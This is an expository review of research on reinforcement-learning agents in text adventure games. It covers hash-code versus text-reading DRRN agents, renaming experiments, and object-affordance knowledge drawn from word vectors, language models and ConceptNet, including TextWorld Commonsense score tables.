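Yao and colleagues trained four versions of the DRRN on 12 Jericho games, leaving out games in which the ordinary version could not score. Each agent had 100,000 steps, spread over eight parallel copies of the game, and each result is the average of three runs.

The versions differed in how much of the language they could use. The ordinary version read full descriptions and commands. Another read full commands but saw only the name of its current location. A third used a hash function to convert each text into a whole number, which determined a random vector. The same text always produced the same vector, but changing one word produced an unrelated one. A person in this agent's place would see the situation as 0x6fc and have to choose between commands such as 0x3a04 and 0x16bb.

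The last version read everything and was also trained on a task Yao and colleagues call inverse dynamics, in which it had to reconstruct the command for a move from the descriptions before and after. It received a bonus for exploring situations where it did this badly.

| Version of the agent | Average final score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRRN | .21 | .38 |
| Location names only | .12 | .35 |
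| Hash codes | .25 | .39 |
| Inverse dynamics | .23 | .40 |

Scores are fractions of each game's maximum, averaged over the 12 games. The final score covers the last 100 plays of training, and the best score is the highest the agent reached at any time.

The hash agent scored lower than the ordinary agent in only one game, Zork I (35.5 against 39.4 out of a possible 350), tied in six and scored higher in five. Its lead in the average comes mostly from Pentari, where it scored 51.9 against 26.5, and without that game the two agents are nearly level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that hashing helps, but much better evidence that it doesn't hurt. When Yao and colleagues let chance events in the games vary from one play to the next, the ordinary, hash and inverse-dynamics agents all averaged around 17% of the maximum score.

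The agent that saw only location names did badly for a different reason. It found high-scoring routes about as often as the others but could not repeat them. In the game Detective, its best score was 350 out of 360, but it averaged only 86 at the end of training, against 290 for the ordinary agent. A player cannot tell from the name "Living Room" whether the trap door in the floor is open. The rest of the description includes this information, and the hash agent can use it because a description with an open trap door gets a different code. These agents needed the text to tell situations apart, and an arbitrary code is enough for that.

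None of the agents played well. The best average score was a quarter of the available points, and people can get much further in these games by thinking about what a lamp or a rope is good for. The experiment therefore shows only that agents trained this way made no use of language at the level they reached, not that language is useless in text games. On Zork I, the inverse-dynamics agent got further than the others, with best scores of 54, 94 and 113 in its three runs, while no run of any other version passed 55. Its extra training is also the closest the experiment comes to teaching affordances, because the agent has to connect commands with the changes they cause.

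Yao and colleagues then tested whether anything the agents had learned about language in Zork I would help in its sequel, Zork III. They froze the networks that read text and trained a new value network on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The inverse-dynamics agent scored about 1 point out of 7, which is low, but agents trained on Zork III alone for ten times as long had reached only about 0.4. The hash agent scored about 0.3, which shows the result of starting over, since its random codes contain nothing learned. The ordinary DRRN did worse than the hash agent, so what it had learned about reading from Zork I's rewards hurt its performance in the sequel.

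### Why renaming makes no difference

Some of this follows from how the agents start. Suppose an agent has no knowledge of language and begins with a random vector for each word, drawn independently from the same distribution. Now suppose a copy of the kitchen game keeps the same rules but changes "towel" to "blick" and "candle" to "dax" in all descriptions and commands. The made-up words would not slow the agent down, because their starting vectors come from the same distribution as those of the real words.

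Suppose one agent trains on a text game and another on a copy in which every word is replaced with a made-up one, such as "blick" for "towel". If each made-up word starts with the same vector as the word it replaces, the two agents compute the same values at the first step. Given the same random numbers, they choose matching commands, receive the same reward and make the same updates, so they match at every later step too. Every assignment of starting vectors to words is equally likely, so the average score over many runs must be the same in both games. So what the agent learns does not depend on "towel" being the English word for a towel.

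The argument has a stronger consequence for unseen objects. Suppose that the trained agent is holding a wet plate in a kitchen with a dishcloth and a candlestick, and that neither word appeared in training. No reward has ever adjusted their vectors, so both are still random draws from the same distribution. If the description treats the two objects alike, then

P[Q(o, *dry plate with dishcloth*) > Q(o, *dry plate with candlestick*)] = ½

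The agent prefers the dishcloth half the time, even if it has dried ten thousand plates with towels.

In practice such an agent can sometimes do better than chance on a word it hasn't seen. The description might call the dishcloth soft, a word that appeared with towels in training. An agent that reads pieces of words might recognise the "cloth" in "tablecloth". Or the valid-action list might omit the candlestick. These clues come from the surroundings of the unseen word. The hash agent can't use the first two, because any change to a description gives it an entirely new code.

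Gruppi and colleagues trained agents for 100 games to put household objects where they belong by choosing from a list of commands. A hash agent scored .58 in games that used words from training and .15 in games with new words. An agent that read the text through a pretrained language model, which was kept fixed during training, scored .66 and .65. The hash agent also scored nothing in Zork I after the experimenters paraphrased the game's descriptions or replaced words with synonyms, although the game was otherwise the same one it had trained on.

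The renaming argument limits what an agent can know in advance, but the agent can still find things out by trying them. *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (2019) tests this with questions such as "Is ghargh edible?" about objects in a TextWorld game. Each object gets a random made-up name, so an agent cannot simply memorise that apples are edible and has to find the ghargh and experiment with it. This procedure works whatever the object is called, and reward can in principle teach it. However, it is a way to discover the game's rules, and eating an unfamiliar object to see what happens would be a poor way to learn in a real kitchen.

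### When the wording does help

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, used six Jericho games to look for a weakness of hash codes that the 12-game experiment did not expose. They begin with a case where hashing should help. In Zork I, a player who goes down through the trap door without a light dies in the dark. The descriptions of a player with and without a lantern differ by one word, so a network that gives similar texts similar values may treat them almost alike, while hash codes distinguish them. The player also needs to remember where the lantern was, since the current description may not mention it.

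Gu and colleagues kept the DRRN's ability to read text and added a hash code summarising where the agent was and the latest description of every place it had visited. The average final score rose from .28 to .36. When they removed the text-reading networks and kept the codes, the average fell to .21, and the score in Zork I fell from 51.2 points to 4.1. Giving the agent a code for the program's true record of the game raised the average only slightly, to .37 with reading and .22 without.

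This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which a hash agent did well. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each agent hashes. The earlier agent hashed the latest message, the player's belongings and the description of the location separately, so two situations with the same belongings shared part of their representation. A single code for the entire situation has no such overlap, so if someone leaves a window ajar, the agent can no longer use anything it has learned about that room.

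The text networks also learned their words from the game, though Gu and colleagues describe their contribution as semantic. The networks would benefit just as much if each word in the six games were consistently replaced with a made-up one, because they rely on overlap between texts. After earning points for *take lamp*, an agent that reads words will value *take sword* more highly, whereas an agent with a code for each whole command will not. This generalisation can teach an agent that taking things tends to earn points, but it gives the agent no reason to expect a lamp to help in the dark before it has tried one there.

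### Learning to cook in unfamiliar kitchens

Yao and colleagues partly blamed their result on the usual experimental setup, in which agents train and test on the same game and memorising is enough. They recommended testing agents on games they had never played. The TextWorld cooking games already tested agents this way. In each game, the player has to find a recipe in a house, gather ingredients from one or more rooms, and prepare them as instructed. A knife slices, dices and chops, a stove fries, and an oven roasts. The player earns a point for each ingredient and each correct preparation, and any mistake ends the game.

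Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, trained agents on 20 or 100 cooking games at each of several difficulty levels and tested them on 20 others. Every game has its own recipe and map, so memorising a sequence of commands doesn't help. An agent has to learn something more general, such as using the stove for one of its everyday purposes, frying, when a recipe calls for fried potato.

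The GATA agent keeps a record of its estimate of the game's current state. The record covers 99 possible objects, places and conditions, and 10 possible relations between them. For every pair of entries and each relation, it contains a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the relation seems to hold. One number might represent whether the carrot is sliced, and another whether the kitchen is north of the bedroom. A network updates the record after every message from the game.

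Adhikari and colleagues first trained GATA's record-keeping network without reward, using recordings of other cooking games. The network learned either to reconstruct the game's messages from its record or to tell the true message from one taken at random. Reward then trained the part of GATA that chooses commands from the list on offer. GATA started with the names of the objects and relations but had to learn how they fit together.

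The best version of GATA scored 24.2% more than an agent working from text alone, averaged over difficulty levels and training sets. On the fourth level, after 100 training games, it earned 25.9% of the available points, while the text-only agent earned 17.7%. Adhikari and colleagues also trained an agent that received a true record of the game's state instead of building its own. In unfamiliar games, this agent earned 95% of the points on each of the two easiest levels, where GATA earned 62.5% and 33%. An agent that always knows the state of the kitchen can learn from reward which tool does which job, so the other agents' low scores may not come from failing to learn what knives and stoves are for. Much of what they lacked was an accurate memory of where things were and what had happened to them.

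By the tests set out earlier, this counts as success with familiar objects in new surroundings. The list of 99 names was fixed in advance, so the test games did not measure whether the agent could work out what an unknown utensil does. Some of what the agent learned applies only to the game. If the recipe calls for diced carrot and the player slices it, the game ends, but a cook could dice the slices.

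### Renaming for language models

The renaming argument does not apply to the successors of these older agents. A pretrained model learns its vector for "towel" from a large amount of text, so replacing the word with "blick" discards some of what the model learned. The drop in score would roughly measure how much of an agent's performance comes from human writing rather than from reward. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the hash experiment with recent language-model agents in the games that Yao and colleagues used, but several experiments from 2026 are similar.

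Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, had models read accounts of past adventures, work out which weapon defeats which kind of guardian, and then apply the rule in a text game. Some versions used ordinary words and others used invented names such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well with both, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with the invented names on some tasks. But the rules linking guardians to weapons were arbitrary, so knowing what an ordinary word such as "ranger" means could not have helped. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a language model to help build a model of an environment from observations. Replacing the names of environments and objects with less informative labels lowered the average reward of its main system, Pinductor, across environments. Even with these labels, the output of 48 of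 Pinductor's 50 runs mentioned MiniGrid, a public collection of simple grid worlds, so the labels did not fully disguise the environments.

Together these two results suggest that names affect a language model's performance when the game world works as its training text would lead it to expect. A household game is such a world, so renaming everything in one should lower a language model's score considerably. Anyone testing this prediction would have to choose the replacement names carefully, because a model can lose points simply by having trouble keeping track of odd labels, which would look like lost knowledge of towels. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that disguising the terms in games' written rules did only mild damage, and that random strings did less harm than numbered placeholders. In *Lomekwi*, by contrast,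 Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) gave Claude Opus a puzzle in which objects had arbitrary labels, and it solved 26 of 40 games when the labels were single letters but fewer when they were random strings or nonsense words.

The valid-action list would also have to be removed. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed search order and one fact about each container are enough to solve ALFWorld, a household text game used to train many language-model agents, and that the list alone supplies that fact. An agent could therefore find and use every blick in the game without knowing what a blick is for.

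## Agents given object knowledge from word vectors and knowledge bases

An agent that starts with no language has to learn by trial and error when a towel is more useful than a candle. One way to reduce this trial and error is to keep the reward training unchanged and give the agent knowledge about objects from outside the game. The knowledge comes from text, either as statistics about words or as facts that volunteers entered into a database, and the agent typically uses it to decide which commands are worth trying.

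If such an agent scores better, the knowledge may have helped it choose the right commands, or the agent may have benefited only from having fewer commands to try. In the second case, a cruder way of shortening the list might have worked as well. Some studies separate these explanations much better than others.

### Adding and subtracting words

The program word2vec uses a large body of text to give each word a vector, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry some meaning. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near "queen". *What can you do with a rock?* (Fulda, Ricks and colleagues, 2017) applies this arithmetic to vectors trained on Wikipedia to find out what people do with an object.

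They began by writing down 15 verbs and nouns that go together, such as *drink* and *water*, *open* and *door*, and *ride* and *horse*. For each pair they subtracted the noun's vector n from the verb's vector v, and then they averaged the differences:

a = (1/15) Σ (vᵢ − nᵢ)

The result, a, points roughly from a thing to what people do with it. To find verbs for a new noun, the program adds a to the noun's vector and returns the verbs nearest to the sum.

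An invented example with two pairs and two numbers per word shows the steps. Suppose "water" is (1, 2) and "drink" is (2, 5), a difference of (1, 3). Suppose "food" is (3, 1) and "eat" is (4, 6), a difference of (1, 5). The average difference is (1, 4). If "soup", which is in neither pair, is (2, 2), the program adds the average to get (3, 6). The closest verb to that point is "eat", followed by "drink".

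With the real vectors, "sword" produced *vanquish, duel, unsheathe, wield, summon, behead, battle, impale, overpower* and *cloak*. "Sword" was not among the 15 nouns, so the method did generalise, and Fulda and colleagues judged such lists at least as relevant as those from more traditional methods. But the list omits cutting, the most ordinary use of a sword, which a simple count of verbs appearing near "sword" in Wikipedia did include. Several of the ten verbs also describe what a fighter does to an enemy, so a player who typed *vanquish sword* would achieve nothing. The results for "king" include both *dethrone*, which other people do to a king, and *abdicate*, which a king does himself. The method finds verbs associated with a noun but does not distinguish who does what to whom.

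The method failed for "apple". The 12 nearest verbs included *install*, *reboot*, *download* and *outsell*, but not *eat*, because each word has a single vector for all its meanings and Wikipedia has more text about the company than about the fruit.

Fulda and colleagues also chose to look for actions that seem reasonable, a narrower set than those that are physically possible. In their example, a person can eat a pencil, but doing so makes no sense. This choice is sensible for a player with limited time, but it directs the method toward usual uses. A person can dry their feet with a shirt, but few people write about it, so "dry" is unlikely to lie near the point that the program searches around for "shirt".

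A second calculation picks out objects that a player can handle. The program uses the difference between the word vectors for "forest" and "tree" as a scale and measures where each noun falls on it. Things near the "tree" end tend to be small enough to manipulate, and things near the "forest" end tend to be large, abstract or in the background. The difference between "building" and "brick" works about as well. The difference between "big" and "small" doesn't work, apparently because the method needs examples of big and small things rather than descriptions of them.

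### A thousand verbs cut to thirty

The agent that used these lists turned the game's text into a hash code, like the hash agent described earlier, and kept a table of estimated values for each command in each situation. It could not understand the text, so all its knowledge of language came from the list of commands it was allowed to try. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than most later ones.

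The baseline agent could combine the 1,000 most common verbs in Wikipedia with any noun in the game's text. The agent with word vectors chose from 30 verbs at each step and at most 15 nouns. Both also had 11 words for moving around and six verbs (get, drop, push, pull, open and close) that the researchers supplied because they work on most objects in these games. Each agent played each of 50 text adventures 1,000 times, entering 1,000 commands per play.

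Fulda and colleagues released two versions of the paper in 2017, with considerably different results. The often-quoted peak scores of 31.45% and 4.45% come from the preprint.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Games with points, baseline | 12 of 50 | 12 of 49 |
| Games with points, with word vectors | 16 of 50 | 18 of 49 |
| Peak score, baseline | 4.45% | 20.84% |
| Peak score, fewer nouns | 4.33% | 23.90% |
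| Peak score, fewer verbs | 23.40% | 57.44% |
| Peak score, fewer of both | 31.45% | 56.84% |

A peak score is the highest score the agent reached during training, as a share of the points available. The improvement over the baseline is about sevenfold in the preprint and less than threefold in the published version. Part of this difference may come from the learning rule, since the agent in the preprint never lowered its estimate of a command's value, while the published version uses the ordinary rule. Shortening the verb list accounts for most of the improvement in both versions, and nearly all of it in the published one. Shortening the noun list made little difference by itself. Combined with the shorter verb list, it raised the peak from 23.40% to 31.45% in the preprint but added nothing in the published version.

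Any shorter verb list might have helped, so Fulda and colleagues also tested other ways of shortening it. One agent received 30 random verbs for each play. Others kept only verbs that appear near the noun in Wikipedia, or verbs that ConceptNet lists for it. The word vectors improved performance in most games, but the other filters did not, because they removed verbs that the player needed to score. The gain therefore depended on which verbs remained, not just on how many.

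I would put limited weight on the random filter, though.

It keeps a given verb only 3% of the time, so an agent that needs *climb* will nearly always lack it. The ConceptNet and word-count filters are fairer comparisons because they also draw on human knowledge. Their failure shows that a filter can contain true facts about an object and still leave out the verb the agent needs.

No agent scored in the remaining 31 games. Many of these games required commands with a preposition, such as *give dagger to wizard*, which none of the agents could produce. The agents could learn to do something to an object, but they could not use one object on another, which is what most tools are for. For example, they could not produce *dry plate with towel*.

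### Better suggestions, or the game's own list

Language models soon replaced word vectors as the source of suggestions. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early pretrained model, on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 text games, none of which were among the 28 test games. The resulting model, CALM, suggests 30 commands at each step, and a DRRN learns from reward which to choose. In Zork I's living room, where a rug hides a trap door, CALM's suggestions include *move rug*, the right command. A simpler version that only counted word sequences in the transcripts suggested *knock on door*, though the door is nailed shut.

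CALM's average score was 69% higher than the previous best model's. In eight games it beat agents that had the valid-action list. A shorter list alone cannot explain this gain, because the valid-action list is also short. But CALM learns both habits of play, such as looking under rugs, and facts about objects from the transcripts, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

A later result casts doubt on whether agents need outside knowledge to do well in these games. In *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network with no language model and no stored facts. During training, it sometimes picked a command at random from the valid-action list and also learned to predict which commands would be on the list. In testing, it had to write its own commands. Over 10 games it averaged 33% of the available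 points, while CALM with its DRRN averaged 15% and the best of the other agents averaged 28%.

Ryu, Fang and colleagues consider the comparison fair because, they write, all the earlier methods used valid commands somewhere in training. CALM's developers say that theirs did not, so the comparison with CALM is uneven. The small network also had knowledge of affordances. It got that knowledge from the game, which listed thousands of times which actions work on which objects. These lists are a better source than Wikipedia for playing Zork I, but an agent in a real kitchen would not have them.

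### What volunteers write about knives

A knowledge base contains facts that people have stated outright, so a program does not have to infer them from patterns of words. In ConceptNet, each fact links two words or phrases by a named relation, as in *(car, UsedFor, driving)*. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with more than 21 million links, 18.1 million of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Facts about what things are for come largely from a project that asked volunteers to write down common sense and from online games that collected it from players. ConceptNet usually gives a word a single entry for all its meanings, so "lead" the metal shares one with "lead" the verb, which can cause the same confusion as "apple" did in the word vectors.

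Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023), in *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, tested how many working commands a program can get from ConceptNet. Their program finds the objects in a game's description, looks each one up and turns the facts into commands. For example, it turns the fact that a door can be opened into *open door*, and the fact that a knife is for slicing tomatoes into *slice tomato with knife*. They then compared the commands with the list of valid actions.

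In 37 Jericho games, the program wrote 12,949 commands, of which 52 (0.4%) were on the list of working commands, or about one for every 24 situations. In simpler games made with TextWorld, 6.4% of the commands were on the list, mostly for eating, opening and closing things. The low rate in Jericho was partly due to trouble finding objects. For example, the program treated a boat in a painting as a boat in the room. It did much better in TextWorld, which supplies a list of objects.

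The volunteers also left out obvious facts. Their entries for "knife" included dividing pills and freeing one's soul, but nobody had written that a person can pick a knife up. This is the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described, and it appears even when a project asks people directly for common sense. When Gelhausen and colleagues added *take* to every object by hand, the number of working commands in the Jericho games rose from 52 to 149.

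The valid-action list is a strict test, because a game rejects many sensible commands that its writer never thought of. Gelhausen and colleagues therefore also asked a person to rate the commands from three of the Jericho games. The rater accepted between 59% and 72% as things one could do with the object, but only about 16% suited the situation. In a backstage scene, *wear glasses* passed, *find trunk* was possible but pointless, and *lie floor* made no sense. ConceptNet therefore holds knowledge about objects, but most of it is of little use to a player at a given moment. An agent limited to these suggestions would usually have been stuck, but Gelhausen and colleagues trained no agent, so their study measures the quality of the suggestions and not any gain in play.

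### A shower that the description leaves out

The game 9:05 begins with the player in bed and late for work. The player has to shower, put on clean clothes and drive to the office, a routine any adult knows. An agent earns a single point at the end, after 25 to 30 exact steps. In *Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense*, Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues (2020) therefore added small rewards along the way, for example for entering the bathroom, taking off dirty clothes and entering the shower.

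Their basic agent builds a graph of facts from the game's text and discards any command that names an object missing from the graph. Two other agents also add facts inferred by language models. One uses COMET, a language model trained on ConceptNet, to infer what a place is likely to contain, and the other asks a pretrained language model questions about the scene. Another agent adds no outside facts to the graph, but uses a pretrained model to favour commands that follow sensibly from the previous ones.

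With the game's text unaltered, the basic agent got stuck after entering the bathroom, and the agent that favoured sensible sequences only sometimes got as far as undressing. The two agents with extra facts reliably got past the shower. Dambekodi and colleagues then deleted every mention of the sink, toilet and shower from the bathroom's description, but left the objects in the game. The two agents with extra facts still completed the bathroom tasks, because they inferred that a bathroom has these things. The other two never got beyond entering the room.

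Here the gain clearly came from knowledge, which helped by giving the agent more commands to try. But the knowledge was mostly about where things are, not what they are for. COMET supplied the fact that bathrooms have showers, and the agent learned to get into the shower because the researchers rewarded it for that. Dambekodi and colleagues also acknowledge that the game is close to ideal for common sense.

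Outside knowledge has been less useful for guiding an agent's choices. In *Fire Burns, Sword Cuts*, Ryu, Shareghi and colleagues used COMET to favour sensible commands whenever the agent was unsure what to do. The average score during training rose in four of nine games, all fantasy adventures, though in Zork III the increase was only from 0.069 to 0.083 points. Scores fell by 1% to 7% in the three games with everyday puzzles, where common sense might be expected to help most. The researchers suspect that tuning the method on Zork I may explain this. When they gave common sense too much weight, the agent lost what it had already learned from reward. *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) reports a similar problem with ConceptNet, which generally helped agents but could overwhelm them in large amounts. Murugesan and colleagues hoped that common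 sense would let agents prune implausible actions, and these results suggest that the pruning has to be selective.

### Affordances as something to read

ScienceWorld, a text game of primary-school science tasks, allows a cleaner comparison. *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (Chhikara, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares four agents with and without ConceptNet's facts about what nearby objects can do and what people use them for. Two of the agents, DRRN and KG-A2C, learn from reward, while RoBERTa and Swift are language models that learn by imitating correct solutions.

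| Agent | Average score without affordances | With affordances |
|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 18.08 | 18.74 |
| KG-A2C | 18.21 | 18.40 |
| RoBERTa | 11.43 | 16.86 |
| Swift | 27.86 | 30.18 |

Scores are out of 100, averaged over 10 tasks and three runs. Adding affordances improved the result in 25 of the 40 combinations of agent and task and made it worse in 13.

Chhikara and colleagues suggest that affordances helped the DRRN by narrowing its search. But the DRRN scores the same valid actions with or without the extra facts, so it had just as many commands to try. Any gain must come from the information the facts added about those commands, and a gain of 0.66 points is small enough to be chance. The two agents that learned from reward benefited very little from knowing what objects are for.

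RoBERTa gained much more, though about nine tenths of its improvement came from two of the 10 tasks. It also received the knowledge differently, through extra training on questions about what objects are for. Some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions on any subject. Chhikara and colleagues do not report a version trained on questions about something unrelated, which would have settled this. Like the DRRN, RoBERTa chose from the valid actions both with and without the added knowledge, so a shorter list of actions cannot explain its gain.

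The facts helped most when they were relevant to the task. All four agents improved on an electricity task, where it is useful to know that a bulb gives light. In tasks about the life stages of animals, the ConceptNet fact was that dogs bark and guard, which does not help an agent work out how long dogs live. In a task that required finding a non-living object, the fact that wires connect things seems to have helped RoBERTa recognise a wire as non-living, even though the agent did not have to connect anything.

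### Looking up and learning

An obvious objection to this work is that the agents look affordances up instead of learning them. In most of these designs, reward never changes the knowledge about objects. Fulda and colleagues fixed their word vectors before play began, and CALM's developers kept reward from changing their model so that it would not adapt to a single game. If the vectors suggest *install apple*, the agent can learn that the command earns nothing, but the vectors will suggest verbs for the next unfamiliar noun in the same way. ConceptNet is even more like a reference book. Its weaknesses, according to *ActionCOMET* (2024), include the need for people to maintain it, searches that require exact word matches, and poor handling of new concepts. An agent that looks up "dishcloth" may find nothing if the entry is for "dish towel".

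Object knowledge given to an agent before play still came from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says more generally that language models learn affordances, or what objects can be used for, mostly because people write about them. It leaves open whether objects mean anything to the models. If the question is whether written language carries enough information to tell an agent what a sword is for, it hardly matters whether the agent learned this during play or beforehand.

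The reply works better for some of these designs than for others. With ConceptNet, a volunteer stated the fact and a program retrieved it, so only the volunteer had learned it. With word vectors, nobody told the program that "wield" goes with "sword". It inferred this from 15 examples and the patterns in Wikipedia, and it can do the same for any noun that Wikipedia contains. COMET falls between the two, because it learned from ConceptNet's entries but can make inferences about things that have no entry.

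But the objection is right about reinforcement learning. Giving "sword" a made-up name would remove the advantage word vectors give on that object but leave the reward training unchanged. So the advantage comes from human writing and from choices the researchers made by hand, including the 15 pairs and the six verbs that work on almost anything. From reward, the agent learned which of the suggested commands earned points in a particular game.

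None of these agents had to pass the novel-use test, and the filters make it harder to pass. An agent saves a great deal of time by trying only the verbs people usually use with a noun, but if a shirt is the only thing that will dry a plate, the filter may remove the command to dry the plate with the shirt before the agent can learn that it works.

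## TextWorld Commonsense, a test on household objects

Researchers tested ConceptNet and word vectors mostly in adventure games, where knowing what a household object is for earns few points. Murugesan and colleagues built the game TextWorld Commonsense around this knowledge. The agent has to tidy a house by putting each object where it belongs, such as an apple in the fridge or a dirty plate in the dishwasher.

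### Building the tidy-up game

The game scatters objects around one or two rooms and gives a point for each one the agent puts in its proper place. Picking an object up earns no points, and putting it in the wrong place only wastes time.

To decide what belongs where, Murugesan and colleagues collected household words from websites that teach English, including the British Council's. They avoided ConceptNet because their agents would use it and might have found the answers there. They ended up with 190 objects and 56 places to put them, across eight kinds of room. Adding adjectives such as "dirty" or "clean red" raised the number of objects to 872.

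Ten people then each judged whether 70 of the game's pairings of an object with a place were reasonable. They said yes in 669 of 700 judgements. They also judged pairings that the game does not count as correct, for which the researchers chose places similar to the right one to make them harder to reject. People called 47 of those 300 reasonable, or about one in six. A player will therefore sometimes put an object in a reasonable place and get no point for it.

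Easy games have one object in one room, medium games have two or three objects in one room, and hard games have six or seven objects in one or two rooms. The agents chose each command from a list of valid actions and had at most 50 commands per game. Each agent trained for 100 games with two thirds of the 190 objects. The researchers then tested it on games with those same objects and on games with the remaining third.

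### One word that changes the answer

In an easy game that Murugesan and colleagues print in full, the player stands in a laundry room with a washing machine, a clothes drier, a shelf, a work table and a bench. A pair of dirty gray underpants lies on the work table. The player needs two commands, one to take them and one to put them in the washing machine.

If the underpants weren't described as "dirty", the drier would also be a reasonable place for them. An agent that relied on a stored fact that underpants go in a drier would therefore get this wrong. It has to combine what it knows about underpants with what it knows about dirt and washing machines. Adjectives also determine where objects belong in other games. In one hard game, a clean pot belongs in the kitchen cupboard, a dirty pot in the dishwasher, and a wet skirt found on a kitchen chair on the clothesline in the backyard.

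### Looking up facts while playing

The agent uses one small network to condense the latest message into a vector and another to combine that vector with earlier ones into s, a summary of the game so far. It also uses a network to turn each command on the valid-action list into a vector, aᵢ.

Meanwhile, a program picks the noun phrases out of the game's text and matches them to entries in ConceptNet. It keeps a list of every entry matched so far and retrieves the links between them. Murugesan and colleagues tried three rules for choosing links:

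- keep every direct link between things the agent has come across
- keep only the links between an object and a place, counting whatever the agent is carrying as an object and everything else as a place
- also add neighbouring entries that the game has not mentioned

The object-and-place rule worked best, so they used it for the main results.

Another network gives each retrieved entry a vector and lets linked entries adjust one another's. For each command, the agent then works out how relevant each entry is to the situation and to that command, and adds the entries up in those proportions to get a vector gᵢ. The probability of choosing command i is

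pᵢ = softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · [s; gᵢ; aᵢ] + b₂) + b₁)

The square brackets join the three vectors end to end. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the commands' scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training on reward adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, along with the networks that produce the vectors, but not the facts themselves. The agent can learn from reward how much a link such as "apples are found in refrigerators" should count when it chooses a command. What it learns could carry over to an object it has never handled, as long as ConceptNet has a link for that object.

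Murugesan and colleagues found that a single ConceptNet fact connects the object to its proper place for only 12.2% of the goals. A chain of up to three links connects them for about two thirds of the goals. For example, "cap" leads to "head", then to "hat", then to "hat rack". A rule that keeps only direct links between objects and places misses such chains, which may be one reason the retrieved facts helped so little.

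### Scores for agents and for people

The table gives the share of available points that agents earned and the average number of commands they used. Agents had to stop after 50 commands. "Seen" means the objects also appeared in the training games.

| Player | Easy, seen | Easy, unseen | Medium, seen | Medium, unseen | Hard, seen | Hard, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic text-only agent | .86 / 17.6 | .79 / 19.9 | .74 / 38.0 | .52 / 43.7 | .54 / 49.2 | .27 / 50.0 |
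| DRRN | .81 / 18.9 | .84 / 19.5 | .73 / 33.4 | .56 / 40.5 | .44 / 46.2 | .18 / 50.0 |
| KG-A2C | .85 / 17.7 | .87 / 18.0 | .72 / 37.2 | .54 / 43.1 | .46 / 49.4 | .22 / 50.0 |
| BERT, not trained on the game | .76 / 25.2 | .72 / 24.8 | .88 / 34.7 | .55 / 41.1 | .52 / 50.0 | .27 / 50.0 |
| Text and retrieved facts | .89 / 14.2 | .83 / 19.1 | .78 / 34.7 | .56 / 41.0 | .51 / 48.5 | .28 / 50.0 |
| Text and hand-picked facts | .92 / 13.7 | .89 / 16.9 | .88 / 29.3 | .71 / 40.0 | .54 / 46.4 | .26 / 50.0 |
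| Text with Numberbatch vectors | .96 / 11.8 | .81 / 19.8 | .85 / 27.1 | .80 / 34.5 | .57 / 44.2 | .29 / 50.0 |
| People | 1.00 / 2.1 | 1.00 / 2.2 | 1.00 / 5.3 | 1.00 / 4.4 | 1.00 / 15.0 | 1.00 / 17.7 |
| Fewest commands possible | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

Sixteen people played 30 games between them, choosing commands from a drop-down list of valid actions. They played each game until every object was in its place, which guaranteed full marks, so the number of commands is the more useful measure. They used very few more than the minimum. In easy games, they used about one unnecessary command in every eight games with seen objects and one in every four with unseen objects. They had no training games, so the distinction between seen and unseen objects did not apply to them.

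The agents were slower than a methodical player who knew nothing about household objects would be. The game has about seven places per room. If an object starts in one place and only one of the other six is right, trying the six in random order takes 3.5 attempts on average. Each attempt takes two commands, so finding the right place takes about seven commands. The best agent needed 11.8 in easy games. Medium games have two or three objects, so the same calculation gives 14 to 21 commands, and no agent averaged fewer than 23. After 100 training games, the agents had not learned to search efficiently without repeating themselves, so their step counts depend on how well they search as well as on what they know about objects.

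An agent that searches methodically runs out of commands in the hard games. Putting away six or seven objects this way would take more than 40 of the 50 allowed commands in a single room, and more when an object has to go to another room. Knowing where things belong should therefore matter most in these games, but with unseen objects every agent used nearly all its commands and put away about two objects at best.

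Missing facts are probably not the main cause. For one version of the agent, Murugesan and colleagues hand-picked the chains of links from ConceptNet that connect each object to its correct place. This nearly gave the agent the answers, though they warn that the selection contained errors and gaps. On hard games with unseen objects, this agent scored .26, slightly less than the agent that retrieved its own facts. None of the agents seem to have been able to keep track of several objects across two rooms.

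### Checking the claim that knowledge always helps

In Murugesan and colleagues' table, the agent with retrieved facts beat the basic text-only agent in five of six comparisons and lost on hard games with seen objects, .51 to .54. They nonetheless write that the agent with commonsense knowledge outperforms the text-only agent "in all cases".

The agent with retrieved facts did less well against the strongest text-only reinforcement-learning agent in each column. KG-A2C, which keeps a graph of the game's state, beat it .87 to .83 on easy games with unseen objects. DRRN tied it at .56 on medium games with unseen objects and used slightly fewer commands. Across the six comparisons, it won three, tied one and lost two. The three wins were by .03, .04 and .01, while its score had a standard deviation of .05 to .10 across ten runs.

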